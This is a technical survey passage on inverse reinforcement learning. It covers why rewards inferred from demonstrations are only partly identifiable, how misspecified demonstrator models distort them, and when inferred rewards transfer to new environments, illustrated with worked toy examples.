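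*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves the converse: any change other than adding a potential-based reward or multiplying the reward by a positive number can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. This explains some well-known failures of extra rewards that were meant to help. For example, a robot that gets a bonus for each step toward its goal, and no penalty for a step away, can collect bonuses forever by stepping back and forth. With a potential-based reward, it would lose the bonus each time it stepped away.

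### A formula for every reward that fits

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for all the rewards that fit a known policy. They assume an entropy-regularized demonstrator, who maximizes the discounted sum of the reward plus λ times the entropy of each choice. This is the causal entropy model of 2010 with a discount factor and an adjustable weight λ.

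Let f(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. Let V(s) be the demonstrator's best achievable total from s, including the entropy bonuses, and let Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] be the total if the next action is a. The demonstrator's policy is then

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)

Taking logarithms, writing out Q and rearranging gives

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

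So every reward that fits has this form, with V as its own value function. Cao and colleagues prove the converse, that replacing V with any function v of the state also gives a reward that fits. Under the model, V(s) must equal λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/λ). If V = v, then Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s), and the sum becomes exp(v(s)/λ) × Σ_a π(a | s). The probabilities add up to 1, so the requirement holds. For γ below 1 the requirement has only one solution, so v is the value function of this reward and π is its policy.

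With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v(s). For 10 states and 5 actions, even an observer with unlimited data has only 40 equations for 50 unknowns.

The term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that a demonstrator who never makes a mistake reveals even less about the reward, only which actions are optimal.

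### A reward that only repeats the demonstrator

Setting v to zero leaves f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s), the log-policy reward. It scores each action by how likely the demonstrator was to take it, without representing the demonstrator's reasons. Adversarial IRL converges to this reward unless its designers restrict the reward to depend only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a version of guided cost learning, a 2016 method that fits rewards to whole trajectories, also converges to it.

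Suppose a walker comes to a fork where the left path leads to a lake and the right path leads to a wood. Her walk ends when she reaches either one, and she goes left 90 percent of the time. With λ = 1, the log-policy reward is log 0.9 = −0.105 for turning left and log 0.1 = −2.303 for turning right. She has no choice to make at the lake or in the wood, so the reward there is log 1 = 0.

If her true reward is 5 at the lake, 2.56 in the wood and 0 at the fork, then with γ = 0.9 the lake is worth 4.5 from the fork and the wood 2.30. Since exp(4.5) is nine times exp(2.30), she also goes left 90 percent of the time under this reward. In the formula, this reward corresponds to v = 5 at the lake, 2.56 in the wood and 4.61 at the fork.

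Now a tree falls across the left path, so anyone who turns left stays at the fork. A planner with the true reward goes right, because staying at the fork gives no reward. A planner with the log-policy reward gets −2.303 for turning right, but turning left every minute forever gives a discounted total of only −0.105/(1 − 0.9) = −1.05, so it never leaves the fork. A planner that also values entropy still turns left on 90 percent of its attempts. When v = 0, the transition probabilities drop out of the formula, so this planner follows the old policy in any environment with the same states and actions.

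Shaping is harmless under any transition probabilities, so it did not cause this failure by itself. The table compares the log-policy reward with the true reward after shaping the true reward with the values above as potentials.

| Reward | Left, reaching the lake | Right, reaching the wood | Left, stopped by the tree | At the lake | In the wood | Best plan after the tree falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
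| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.56 | Go right |
| True, after shaping | −0.105 | −2.30 | −0.46 | 0 | 0 | Go right |
| Log-policy | −0.105 | −2.30 | −0.105 | 0 | 0 | Turn left forever |

Before the tree fell, the second and third rewards gave the same value to everything that could happen, so they couldn't be distinguished by observing any number of walks on the open path. They differ only in the value they give a left turn that doesn't reach the lake. The shaped reward depends on where the walker ends up, while the log-policy reward gives the turn a fixed value based on the old outcome.

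### Small changes in the odds

The new environment doesn't have to contain anything as drastic as a fallen tree. If an action has several possible outcomes, an observer can raise the reward for one and lower it for another so that the average, and therefore the demonstrator's behavior, stays the same.

The cyclist from the beginning finds the gate to the towpath open nine times in ten. If we add 1 point to her reward whenever she gets through and subtract 9 whenever the gate is shut, the average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the new reward fits her old behavior perfectly. If the gate is later open only eight times in ten, the average change becomes 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. Adding 100 and subtracting 900 would have fit her old behavior just as well, but would now lower the value of heading for the towpath by 100.

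*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves this in general. If some actions have different transition probabilities in two environments, we can choose any average rewards for those actions in the second and find a reward function that produces them while still fitting the demonstrations in the first. This is a worst case, and a sensible selection rule might never pick such a reward function. But then any success in the new environment comes from the selection rule and not from the demonstrations. The proof also requires that rewards can depend on the next state, because it relies on raising the reward for one outcome of an action while lowering it for another. This is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

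Economists call a related problem the Lucas critique. Cao and colleagues quote Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a model fitted to the old rules will be misleading.

### What a second policy adds

Shaping terms cancel only if the demonstrator discounts at the rate used in the shaping. Suppose a reward is shaped for γ = 0.95, and a second demonstrator with the same true reward discounts at 0.25. For her, the potential added on entering a state no longer cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, and 0.70 × Φ(s′) is left over for every state she enters. Unless the potentials are all equal, this remainder will usually change her behavior. An observer who sees both policies can then reject the shaped reward.

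Cao and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Two demonstrators share a reward f(s, a) but differ in their discount factors, transition probabilities, or both. The formula expresses f in terms of either the first policy and its values v or the second policy and its values ṽ. With n states and k actions, setting the two expressions equal gives nk equations for 2n unknown values. If the solutions differ only by an additive constant, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

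They tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Six searches with different starting points, given only the policy for γ = 0.95, all reproduced that policy almost perfectly but arrived at wrong rewards. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, every search recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

The theorem's condition is awkward to check directly. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) replaced it with an equivalent calculation. For each action a, the calculation places I − γ_1 P_a for the first environment next to I − γ_2 P̃_a for the second, then stacks these pairs for all the actions into a table with 2n columns. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the table's rank (its number of independent columns)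 is 2n − 1. If the environments differ only in the discount factor, it is enough to stack the differences P_a1 − P_a for all the other actions and check that the resulting table has rank n − 1.

Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in all 100 random problems they tested with 18 states. A grid of 100 squares also met the rank requirement, both when the two demonstrators faced different amounts of random movement and when only their discount factors differed. In each case they recovered the reward numerically.

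Real observers have to estimate the transition probabilities, and a small error can change the table's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a version of the test with a safety margin. It requires the table's second-smallest singular value to exceed a multiple of the estimation error, which is about 3 with five actions and a largest discount factor of 0.95. This singular value measures how close the table is to losing another independent column. Cao and colleagues add that the equations can magnify errors in the estimated policies even when they have a unique solution. Extra data helps only after the test is passed, and the 1/n rate of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also assumes that the weights are unique.

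### A walk that fails the test

Suppose the walker returns to the fork after a minute at the lake or in the wood and then chooses again. If we add 9 points to her reward for each minute at the fork and subtract 10 for each minute at either destination, the changes cancel when γ = 0.9, because each gain of 9 is followed by a discounted loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9. A reward under which she likes the fork and dislikes the lake and the wood therefore fits her choices as well as the true one.

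Observing her under another discount factor does not help. The additions to the reward no longer cancel, but she collects the same ones whichever way she turns. The differences between her two transition tables have rank 1, and the test requires rank 2. Swapping the two paths helps a little, because it shows that she likes the lake rather than left turns. But it doesn't show how either destination compares with the fork, and the larger table has rank 4 instead of 5. If somebody puts a bench at the fork, a planner with the altered reward will sit there forever.

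The walk fails because she has to alternate between the fork and a destination. If she could also stay another minute at the lake or in the wood, policies for two discount factors would be enough.

For some problems, no number of demonstrators is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. A walker may love sunshine, but she can't affect the weather, so a bonus for sunny minutes changes none of her choices.

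### Transfer without the true reward

A planner doesn't need to know about the sunshine bonus, because the planner can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a second rank test for the weaker goal of planning in a third environment. Two policies are enough for this exactly when also observing a demonstrator in the third environment wouldn't narrow down the reward any further. If the test fails, some reward that fits both policies leads to a suboptimal policy there.

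One experiment used a 400-state grid in which wind pushes the agent around. The reward is not identifiable there because the wind is exogenous, meaning the agent's actions don't affect it. Demonstrators in four environments with different winds revealed as much about the reward as such demonstrators could, so a fifth added nothing. The recovered reward differed from the true one but still produced the right policy under wind conditions that none of the demonstrators had faced.

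A model of a firm's investment decisions gave a similar result. The firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates outside its control. With policies from two levels of volatility, the rank was 552, far below the required 799. Those two policies were still enough to predict the firm's behavior at a much higher volatility. When Rolland and colleagues also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the demonstrations determined the reward exactly.

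The delivery robot's reward has only two features, but these theorems don't apply to it. They assume that the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, and the robot's demonstrator always takes route A.

### When the reward depends only on the state

A single policy can be enough if the observer knows that the reward doesn't depend on the action. The formula must then give the same f(s) for every action in a state, which puts further conditions on v. Cao and colleagues show exactly when these conditions determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that the rank test is the same as the one for two discount factors.

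This result also repairs the transfer proof for adversarial IRL. Decomposability, the condition that chains of links connect all the states, isn't sufficient by itself. If a walker has only one action, and chance then carries her to any state, all the states are linked, but she never makes a choice and so reveals nothing about her reward. Cao and colleagues prove that decomposability is necessary and sufficient in two cases, when every action has only one possible outcome or when each state offers at least as many sufficiently different actions as there are possible next states. Decomposability fails for the walker who alternates between the fork and a destination, as it did for the knight on the chessboard.

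The assumption that the reward depends only on the state can also be false. Such a reward cannot explain most policies, because there are many more equations than unknown values. If the demonstrator minds steep climbs or sharp turns, the equations may have no solution. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the values that come closest to solving them, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

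A known deadline can separate present from future rewards in much the same way. No steps follow the last one, so if the final payoff is known, the demonstrator's choice there reflects only the immediate reward. Earlier choices reflect both immediate and future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that the policy over the whole period determines the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time and the possible paths are varied enough. One requirement is that there is some time at which the demonstrator could be in any of the states.

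### Letting the observer set the choices

Observing a demonstrator in two environments is useful only if the environments happen to differ in the right way. Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments. They assume that the agent is perfectly optimal, that its reward depends on the state, and that the observer can choose any transition probabilities.

The observer first finds the best state by a knockout tournament. In each pair of states, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so the agent's choice shows which state it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

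Next, the observer offers a gamble in each of the other states. The agent can stay where it is forever, or accept a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. If it is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each new environment halves the range in which the indifference point could lie, for every state at once. For 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 environments, with seven for each tournament and seven for the gambles. It recovers the complete reward except for its scale and zero point.

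Few observers have such power. A psychologist can move the walls of a mouse's maze but can't make the mouse jump from one corner to another. When the choice of environments is limited in this way, Amin and Singh propose running each experiment in the environment that would eliminate the most remaining rewards in the worst case. They prove that this greedy rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy.

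One study simulated 10×10 mazes in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 point each and the rest were worth nothing. It ran the largest-margin program introduced in 2000 on 100 different mazes, one at a time, with a range of penalties. Even the best combination of maze and penalty misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points. When an agent takes the shortest route to the large prize, its path shows little about how it values the small ones. In a maze with the large prize 11 steps away and a small one 4 steps away, the agent's choice shows how it weighs the two.

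### Which gaps matter for which purpose

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the evidence would lead to the same result in the intended use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* applies this criterion to several kinds of evidence, assuming for each kind unlimited data from a single environment and a correct model of the person who supplied it.

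| Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfect optimizer who sometimes takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Choices of an entropy-regularized demonstrator | Potential shaping, and trades between outcomes of the same action |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
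| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, down to single steps | Only rewards for steps that can't happen |

All four are sufficient for computing an optimal policy in the same environment. But the first row applies only with its qualification, which the delivery robot's demonstrator doesn't meet because he never takes route B.

Comparisons without noise can reveal less about a reward than noisy ones. If a person always correctly ranks a day at the lake above a day in the woods, and the woods above staying home, we learn only the order of the options. We can't tell whether a certain day in the woods is better than an even chance of the lake or home. If the person makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, the frequency of mistakes also shows how far apart the options are. This inference depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula exactly.

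Combining two kinds of evidence narrows the set of possible rewards whenever each kind rules out rewards that the other allows. In a fixed environment, most kinds of evidence fail to rule out similar sets of rewards, so the paper recommends using data from several environments instead.

### Assuming that the reward is simple

An observer who can't collect such data has to make an assumption about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies demonstrators whose reward may change during the task. The free values v(s) can then differ at every time step, so even more rewards fit the behavior than if the reward were fixed. Shehab and colleagues look for the simplest reward that fits, whereas some methods return the center of the set of fitting rewards, called a reward centroid.

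One of their methods finds the reward that changes the fewest times. It works backward from the end of the task, after which the demonstrator can collect no more reward, and extends each stretch for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the policy. When none can, it records a change and starts a new stretch. Shorter stretches are never harder to explain than longer ones, so making each stretch as long as possible minimizes the number of changes. The method finds an exact optimum in polynomial time, which is unusual for problems that involve minimizing the number of nonzero entries.

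Their other method looks for the smallest number of features whose weighted sums can explain the policy at every step. The designer doesn't have to name the features in advance. This problem is harder, and they solve an approximation of it. They report that in several gridworlds the recovered rewards were easier to interpret and transferred better than those of existing methods.

Like the penalty in the 2000 program, these rules choose well when the true reward is simple in the sense they assume. But a walker who tires a little each minute has a reward that changes at every step. If a constant reward also explains her route, the first method will return the constant reward, and a planner that relies on it will send her on walks she is too tired to take.

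## Demonstrators who do not act as the method assumes (2017–2026)

Even an observer with unlimited data needs a model of how the demonstrator turns a reward into actions. Most methods assume that the demonstrator is always optimal, is noisily optimal (Boltzmann-rational), as in the Bayesian method of 2007, or balances reward against the entropy of their choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that all three models are very simple compared with the real link between people's preferences and their actions. If the assumed model is wrong (misspecified), the observer can infer the wrong reward however long they watch.

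Habit alone can cause this. Suppose the delivery robot's demonstrator cares only about delivering the parcel (d = 1, b = 0) and is noisily optimal, except that habit multiplies his odds of taking the blue corridor, route A, by four. He takes A on 74.5 percent of his trips, B on 18.6 percent and C on 6.9 percent. An observer who doesn't know about the habit mistakes it for a liking for tiles and infers d = 1 and b = 0.35. Seeing more trips would only make the observer more confident in these values. With these values, D scores 2.08 and E scores 1.35 in the new building, so the robot takes D and delivers nothing.

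### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone isn't enough to infer a demonstrator's biases along with the reward, which would be an obvious remedy. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward and a planner, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair fits if its planner, given its reward, produces the observed policy.

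Three explanations of the cyclist who always heads for the towpath predict the same action in every situation. In the first, she likes the towpath and plans rationally. In the second, she hates it and her planner reliably picks the worst action. An anti-rational planner with reward −R does exactly what a rational planner with reward R does. In the third, she has no preferences, and her planner produces this policy whatever the reward is.

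The third kind of planner works with any reward, so every reward fits every policy. A robot acting on the person's behalf therefore has no safe policy, because for any policy it follows, some reward that fits the person's behavior gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

### Does simplicity pick out the right pair?

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward.

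1. Take the shortest program for any pair that fits.
2. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward gives a program for the policy.
3. A few more lines turn the policy into an indifferent planner with zero reward. A few different lines turn it into a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that looks only at the next reward.
4. So these degenerate pairs are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair.

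This holds even for a perfectly rational cyclist. The indifferent planner can contain her rational planner and her preference for the towpath as a subroutine and use them to choose each action, even though the reward assigned to her is zero.

Under this argument, the right pair could still be a few lines shorter, and a strict preference for brevity would then favor it. But the difference is a constant that depends on the programming language and doesn't grow with more observations. Someone could design a language in which the right pair has the shortest description, but they would need to know the right pair first.

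Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger claim, that any reasonable account of a real person is much longer than the degenerate ones, so simplicity would favor the wrong answer. They call this a conjecture and support it with examples. Seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a reasonable planner has to specify how much of each price is bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. These examples show that separating bias from preference takes many decisions, but they don't prove that no short rule could settle them.

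The case of the reversed reward doesn't depend on the conjecture. Turning a maximizing planner into a minimizing one takes about as much code as the reverse, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's reward from its exact opposite. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone doesn't help either, because the simplest reward is zero.

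### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that preferences can be inferred with the help of a small number of normative assumptions, meaning assumptions that do not come from observing behavior. People must already share some of these, because they constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. One such assumption, that planners do not systematically do the worst thing, would rule out the explanation that the cyclist hates the towpath.

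One approach starts from noisy rationality and lets the planner adapt to the person's mistakes. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from demonstrations of similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Other researchers write a particular bias into the model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists versions of IRL for people who discount the future hyperbolically and for people who are sensitive to risk.

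The bias may also lie in what the person notices. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models decision-makers with limited attention who must reach a goal without hitting cones or parked cars. For comparison, it fits a standard IRL model that assumes unlimited attention and can explain the behavior only through bonuses for visiting patches of ice. If a driver crosses the ice because they overlooked it, that model can represent the crossing only as a preference for ice, just as the delivery observer concludes that the demonstrator likes tiles.

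A demonstrator's good decisions can look like mistakes when the observer's records are incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study medical records that leave out things the clinician could see. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the clinician's actions optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops another common assumption, that the person's policy stays fixed, and infers preferences from someone who is still learning.

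The process that produces the behavior can also be evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he has been betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and be judging his hand from the probabilities, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging his hand from his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but her call fits both. Someone who could read her decision procedure would see whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, provided they knew what its symbols stood for. If Alice is human, they would need to know what the symbols in her brain stand for.

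A simpler test might be enough for the delivery demonstrator. The building's managers could move the blue tiles to route B. He would then stay in his old corridor if he used it out of habit, or switch to route B if he liked the tiles. But this test again relies on an assumption about him, that his habit is tied to the corridor and not to the color of the floor.

### Which departures are harmless

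Skalse and Abate (2022) study how far a demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the observer's inference fails. They judge the inferred reward in the demonstrator's own environment by two standards. The looser standard requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. For each model, they prove exactly which departures still allow the observer to meet each standard, given unlimited data.

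| Assumed model | Harmless if only the optimal policies must be right | Harmless if the whole ranking must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Noisily optimal | Any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action and takes the best actions most often | A wrong noise level |
| Entropy-maximizing | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the reward, which leaves the robot's choice between D and E unchanged.

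The middle row covers demonstrators whose mistakes follow no particular formula, as long as they take equally good actions with equal probability. The delivery demonstrator breaks this rule because he takes A more often than B, although both deliver the parcel.

### How to measure the error

A demonstrator who took A on 51 percent of his deliveries and B on 49 percent would break the rule too, though the observer would infer a weight of only 0.01 per tile. To distinguish small errors from large ones, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between rewards called STARC, which is defined for a given environment and discount factor and calculated in three steps.

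1. For each reward, consider all the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by trades between outcomes of the same action, and take the smallest one (the one with the lowest sum of squares).
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale doesn't matter.
3. Take half the distance between the two results.

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if their rankings are opposite. A reward that treats all policies as equal is 0.5 away from every other reward. (Skalse and Abate also give about 0.5 for rewards at right angles, but their formula gives 0.71.) The distance limits the harm of using the wrong reward. If someone replaces one policy with another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly, the true return falls by at most a constant times the distance times the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

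If we treat each of the delivery demonstrator's routes as one action in a single state, the smallest equivalent reward is the list of returns minus their average. In the first building, routes A, B and C have returns of 1, 1 and 0 under the true reward and 2.39, 1 and 0 under the inferred one, and the distance between the rewards is 0.30. In the new building, the two rewards rank D and E in opposite orders, so the distance is 1.

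### Small mistakes with large effects

Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to a nearly correct reward. In the 2024 paper, they prove that this is not guaranteed. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the demonstrator's, the error cannot be bounded below 0.5 in every environment where actions matter. This result holds for all three standard models.

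Suppose a demonstrator can go straight to a finish or stop at a café first. The observer assumes γ = 0.90, but the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.91. Adding 900 points for reaching the café and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it is potential shaping for γ = 0.90, so any reward that fits under the observer's assumption fits equally well after these changes. At γ = 0.91, the changes lower the value of stopping at the café by 10 points (900 − 910 = −10), which reverses any preference for the café of less than 10 points. Changes a thousand times as large would also cancel at γ = 0.90, but would lower that value by 10,000 points at γ = 0.91.

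The same holds for wrong transition probabilities, even if only one action's probabilities are slightly wrong. As with the cyclist's gate, changes to the rewards for an action's different outcomes can cancel under one set of probabilities but not under another. Skalse and Abate describe two rewards that are equivalent on a slippery floor but exact opposites on a dry one, where the first rewards going right and the second punishes it.

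Their third result concerns small changes in the observed policy. A demonstrator with a tiny preference for one action over another might choose it 50.1 percent of the time, while one with the opposite preference would choose it 49.9 percent of the time. The two policies are almost identical, but the distance between the rewards is 1. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping. Requiring a minimum size for what is left after step 1 above would exclude demonstrators who are almost indifferent, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

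All three results concern the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards can remove such pairs, as long as the set still contains the true reward. For example, if only one transition can carry a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm, because the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal.

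### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They assume the observer knows the reward except for some parameters θ, and that the data would determine θ uniquely if the observer had the right model of the demonstrator. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, and model error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model gives the demonstrator's exact action probabilities and grows as its predictions get worse.

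Hong and colleagues begin with a worst case. For any recorded data in a problem with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they prefer low or high numbers. The person follows the model except when θ is below 0.001, when they overrate a tiny interval next to 1 by a factor of a billion. The observer sees the person choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the deviation from the model has to occur exactly at the recorded action.

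Their main theorem excludes such quirks by a condition called strong log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downward by at least a fixed amount c everywhere. Roughly, once an action starts to lose favor as a parameter rises, it can't regain it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Under this condition,

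expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error

with the model error averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits. A model that is twice as good halves the bound.

The bound can still be large. For a noisily optimal choice between routes A and B, the curvature is 16 × P(A) × P(B), which is close to zero when one route is almost certain. The factor 2/c is at least 7 if the weight per tile can be as high as 1, and at least 370 if it can be as high as 2. Hong and colleagues also show that a wrong discount factor causes a model error at most proportional to the size of the mistake in the discount factor. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, their formula limits the model error to 11. By comparison, if a person always takes the same one of the five actions, predicting uniformly at random gives an error of 1.6.

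The condition can also fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a 3×3 grid in which going up from the center is best when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

### Grids, a lunar lander and ten people

Hong and colleagues therefore tested whether natural biases behave as the theorem predicts. In three small grids, the agent moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. It could stop at a waypoint worth 1 point or continue past lava to a goal worth more, and the observer had to infer how much more. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the random moves, and others gave too much weight to the near future. As either bias grew, the reward error rose at most in proportion to the model error.

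The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the tests used three positions. Demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game produced the same pattern as in the grids.

Finally, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate their combined flights, and the observer's model mixed this policy with a near-optimal player. As the imitation policy's share increased, the reward error fell, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the reward.

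This is good evidence that ordinary biases need not be disastrous, but the tests were favorable in two ways. Each had only one unknown number, so rewards could not cancel along the way. In the human test, each improvement also moved the model straight toward the players' actual behavior. Researchers trying to improve a model don't know that direction and may correct one bias while missing another.

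### Why the conclusions differ

The two sets of theorems are compatible because they address different problems. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any transition and require a guarantee that covers them all. Hong and colleagues allow only rewards that can be distinguished using the data, and they average over the data. Suppose the only unknown is the value of a goal five steps away. A noisily optimal demonstrator with γ = 0.91 weighs it against a known immediate reward, and the observer assumes γ = 0.90. The observer then overestimates the goal's value by a factor of (0.91/0.90)^5, or about 6 percent. In the café example, the observer assumes the same wrong discount factor, but two rewards can vary freely and the error has no limit.

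Skalse and Abate object that the data rarely determine a unique reward in practice, and that Hong and colleagues leave open how often log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two rewards can be close and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, the delivery demonstrator's true weights are (1, 0) and the inferred weights are (1, 0.35). The squared distance is only 0.12, but the robot stops delivering in the new building.

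*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals directly with new environments. It assumes an entropy-regularized demonstrator whose behavior in every environment fits a single reward close to the true one. Given enough data, acting on the learned reward in a new environment then loses about as much return as the demonstrator would lose there. The delivery demonstrator meets this assumption only if he would also act on the inferred weights in the new building, taking D about twice as often as E. If he would instead walk past the blue tiles and deliver the parcel, those weights do not describe his behavior there, and the guarantee does not apply.

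## When the best-scoring reward fails the task (2023–2024)

An IRL method rates a reward by how well it explains the demonstrator's behavior, but a designer needs a reward whose best policies complete the task. The blue-tile reward explains route A but fails in the new building. Zhou and Li define this mismatch formally, and their protagonist-antagonist method is designed to avoid it.

### Acceptable policies

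Zhou and Li describe a task by a set of acceptable policies and a partial order over all policies, which may leave some pairs unranked. The only requirement is that every acceptable policy rank at least as high as every unacceptable one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, policies rank by return and only the optimal ones are acceptable. The definition also covers looser goals, such as delivering at least 90 percent of the parcels.

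A reward r is task-aligned if every acceptable policy has a higher return under r than every unacceptable one. With U_r(π) for the return of policy π, this means

U_r(π) < the smallest U_r(π′) among acceptable policies π′, for every unacceptable π

This condition doesn't involve the demonstrator, so a task-aligned reward can differ from the demonstrator's own, and the demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal under the task-aligned reward.

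In the first office building, routes A and B are acceptable and route C is not. Their returns are d + 4b, d and 0, so a reward is task-aligned there if d and d + 4b are both above zero. The blue-tile reward (d = 0, b = 1) is misaligned there because B only ties with C, but a robot optimizing it still takes A and delivers every parcel. The weights the margin rule chose without B (0.24 and 0.97) are task-aligned in the first building but not in the new one, where they favor D. Task alignment depends on how a reward ranks the policies available in one environment, so it can be lost when the environment changes.

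*PAGAR* (Zhou and Li, 2023), an earlier version of the work, used a weaker definition. A reward counted as aligned if every policy with a high enough return succeeds and every policy with a low enough return fails. Policies in between could succeed or fail. Under that definition, the reward chosen by IRL is misaligned exactly when its optimal policy fails, so the blue-tile reward counts as aligned in the first building. The 2024 definition also covers suboptimal policies, which is useful because training usually stops before it reaches the optimum.

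### A score that should never exceed zero

Zhou and Li write the margin objective of IRL as a score for each reward:

J(r) = U_r(E) − max over all policies π of U_r(π)

Here U_r(E) is the average return of the recorded demonstrations. They attribute this objective to Ng and Russell, but its maximum covers every policy, including the demonstrator's own, whereas the older margin programs compared the demonstrator only with other policies.

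If some available policy would visit each state and take each action as often as the recordings do on average, then U_r(E) is that policy's return. This cannot exceed the best return, so no reward can score above zero. The zero reward scores exactly zero, and so does every other reward in the feasible set. In the first building, "reward delivery", "reward blue tiles" and the zero reward therefore tie for the highest score, and the objective gives no reason to choose among them.

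Zhou and Li also use an entropy-regularized version, which adds the policy's entropy to the quantity being maximized. The added term breaks many of these ties. The zero reward now scores lower than a reward whose randomized policy matches the demonstrations, unless the demonstrator acts completely at random.

With only a few recordings, the plain score can rise above zero, but for a bad reason. Suppose an observer records ten of the cyclist's attempts to reach the towpath, and the reward may depend on whether she found the gate open, found it shut or chose the road. Each reward lies between −1 and 1. The gate is open nine times in ten, but in the recordings it is open a share q of the time. If heading for the towpath is her best policy under the reward, the score is

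J = q × R(open) + (1 − q) × R(shut) − [0.9 × R(open) + 0.1 × R(shut)] = (q − 0.9) × (R(open) − R(shut))

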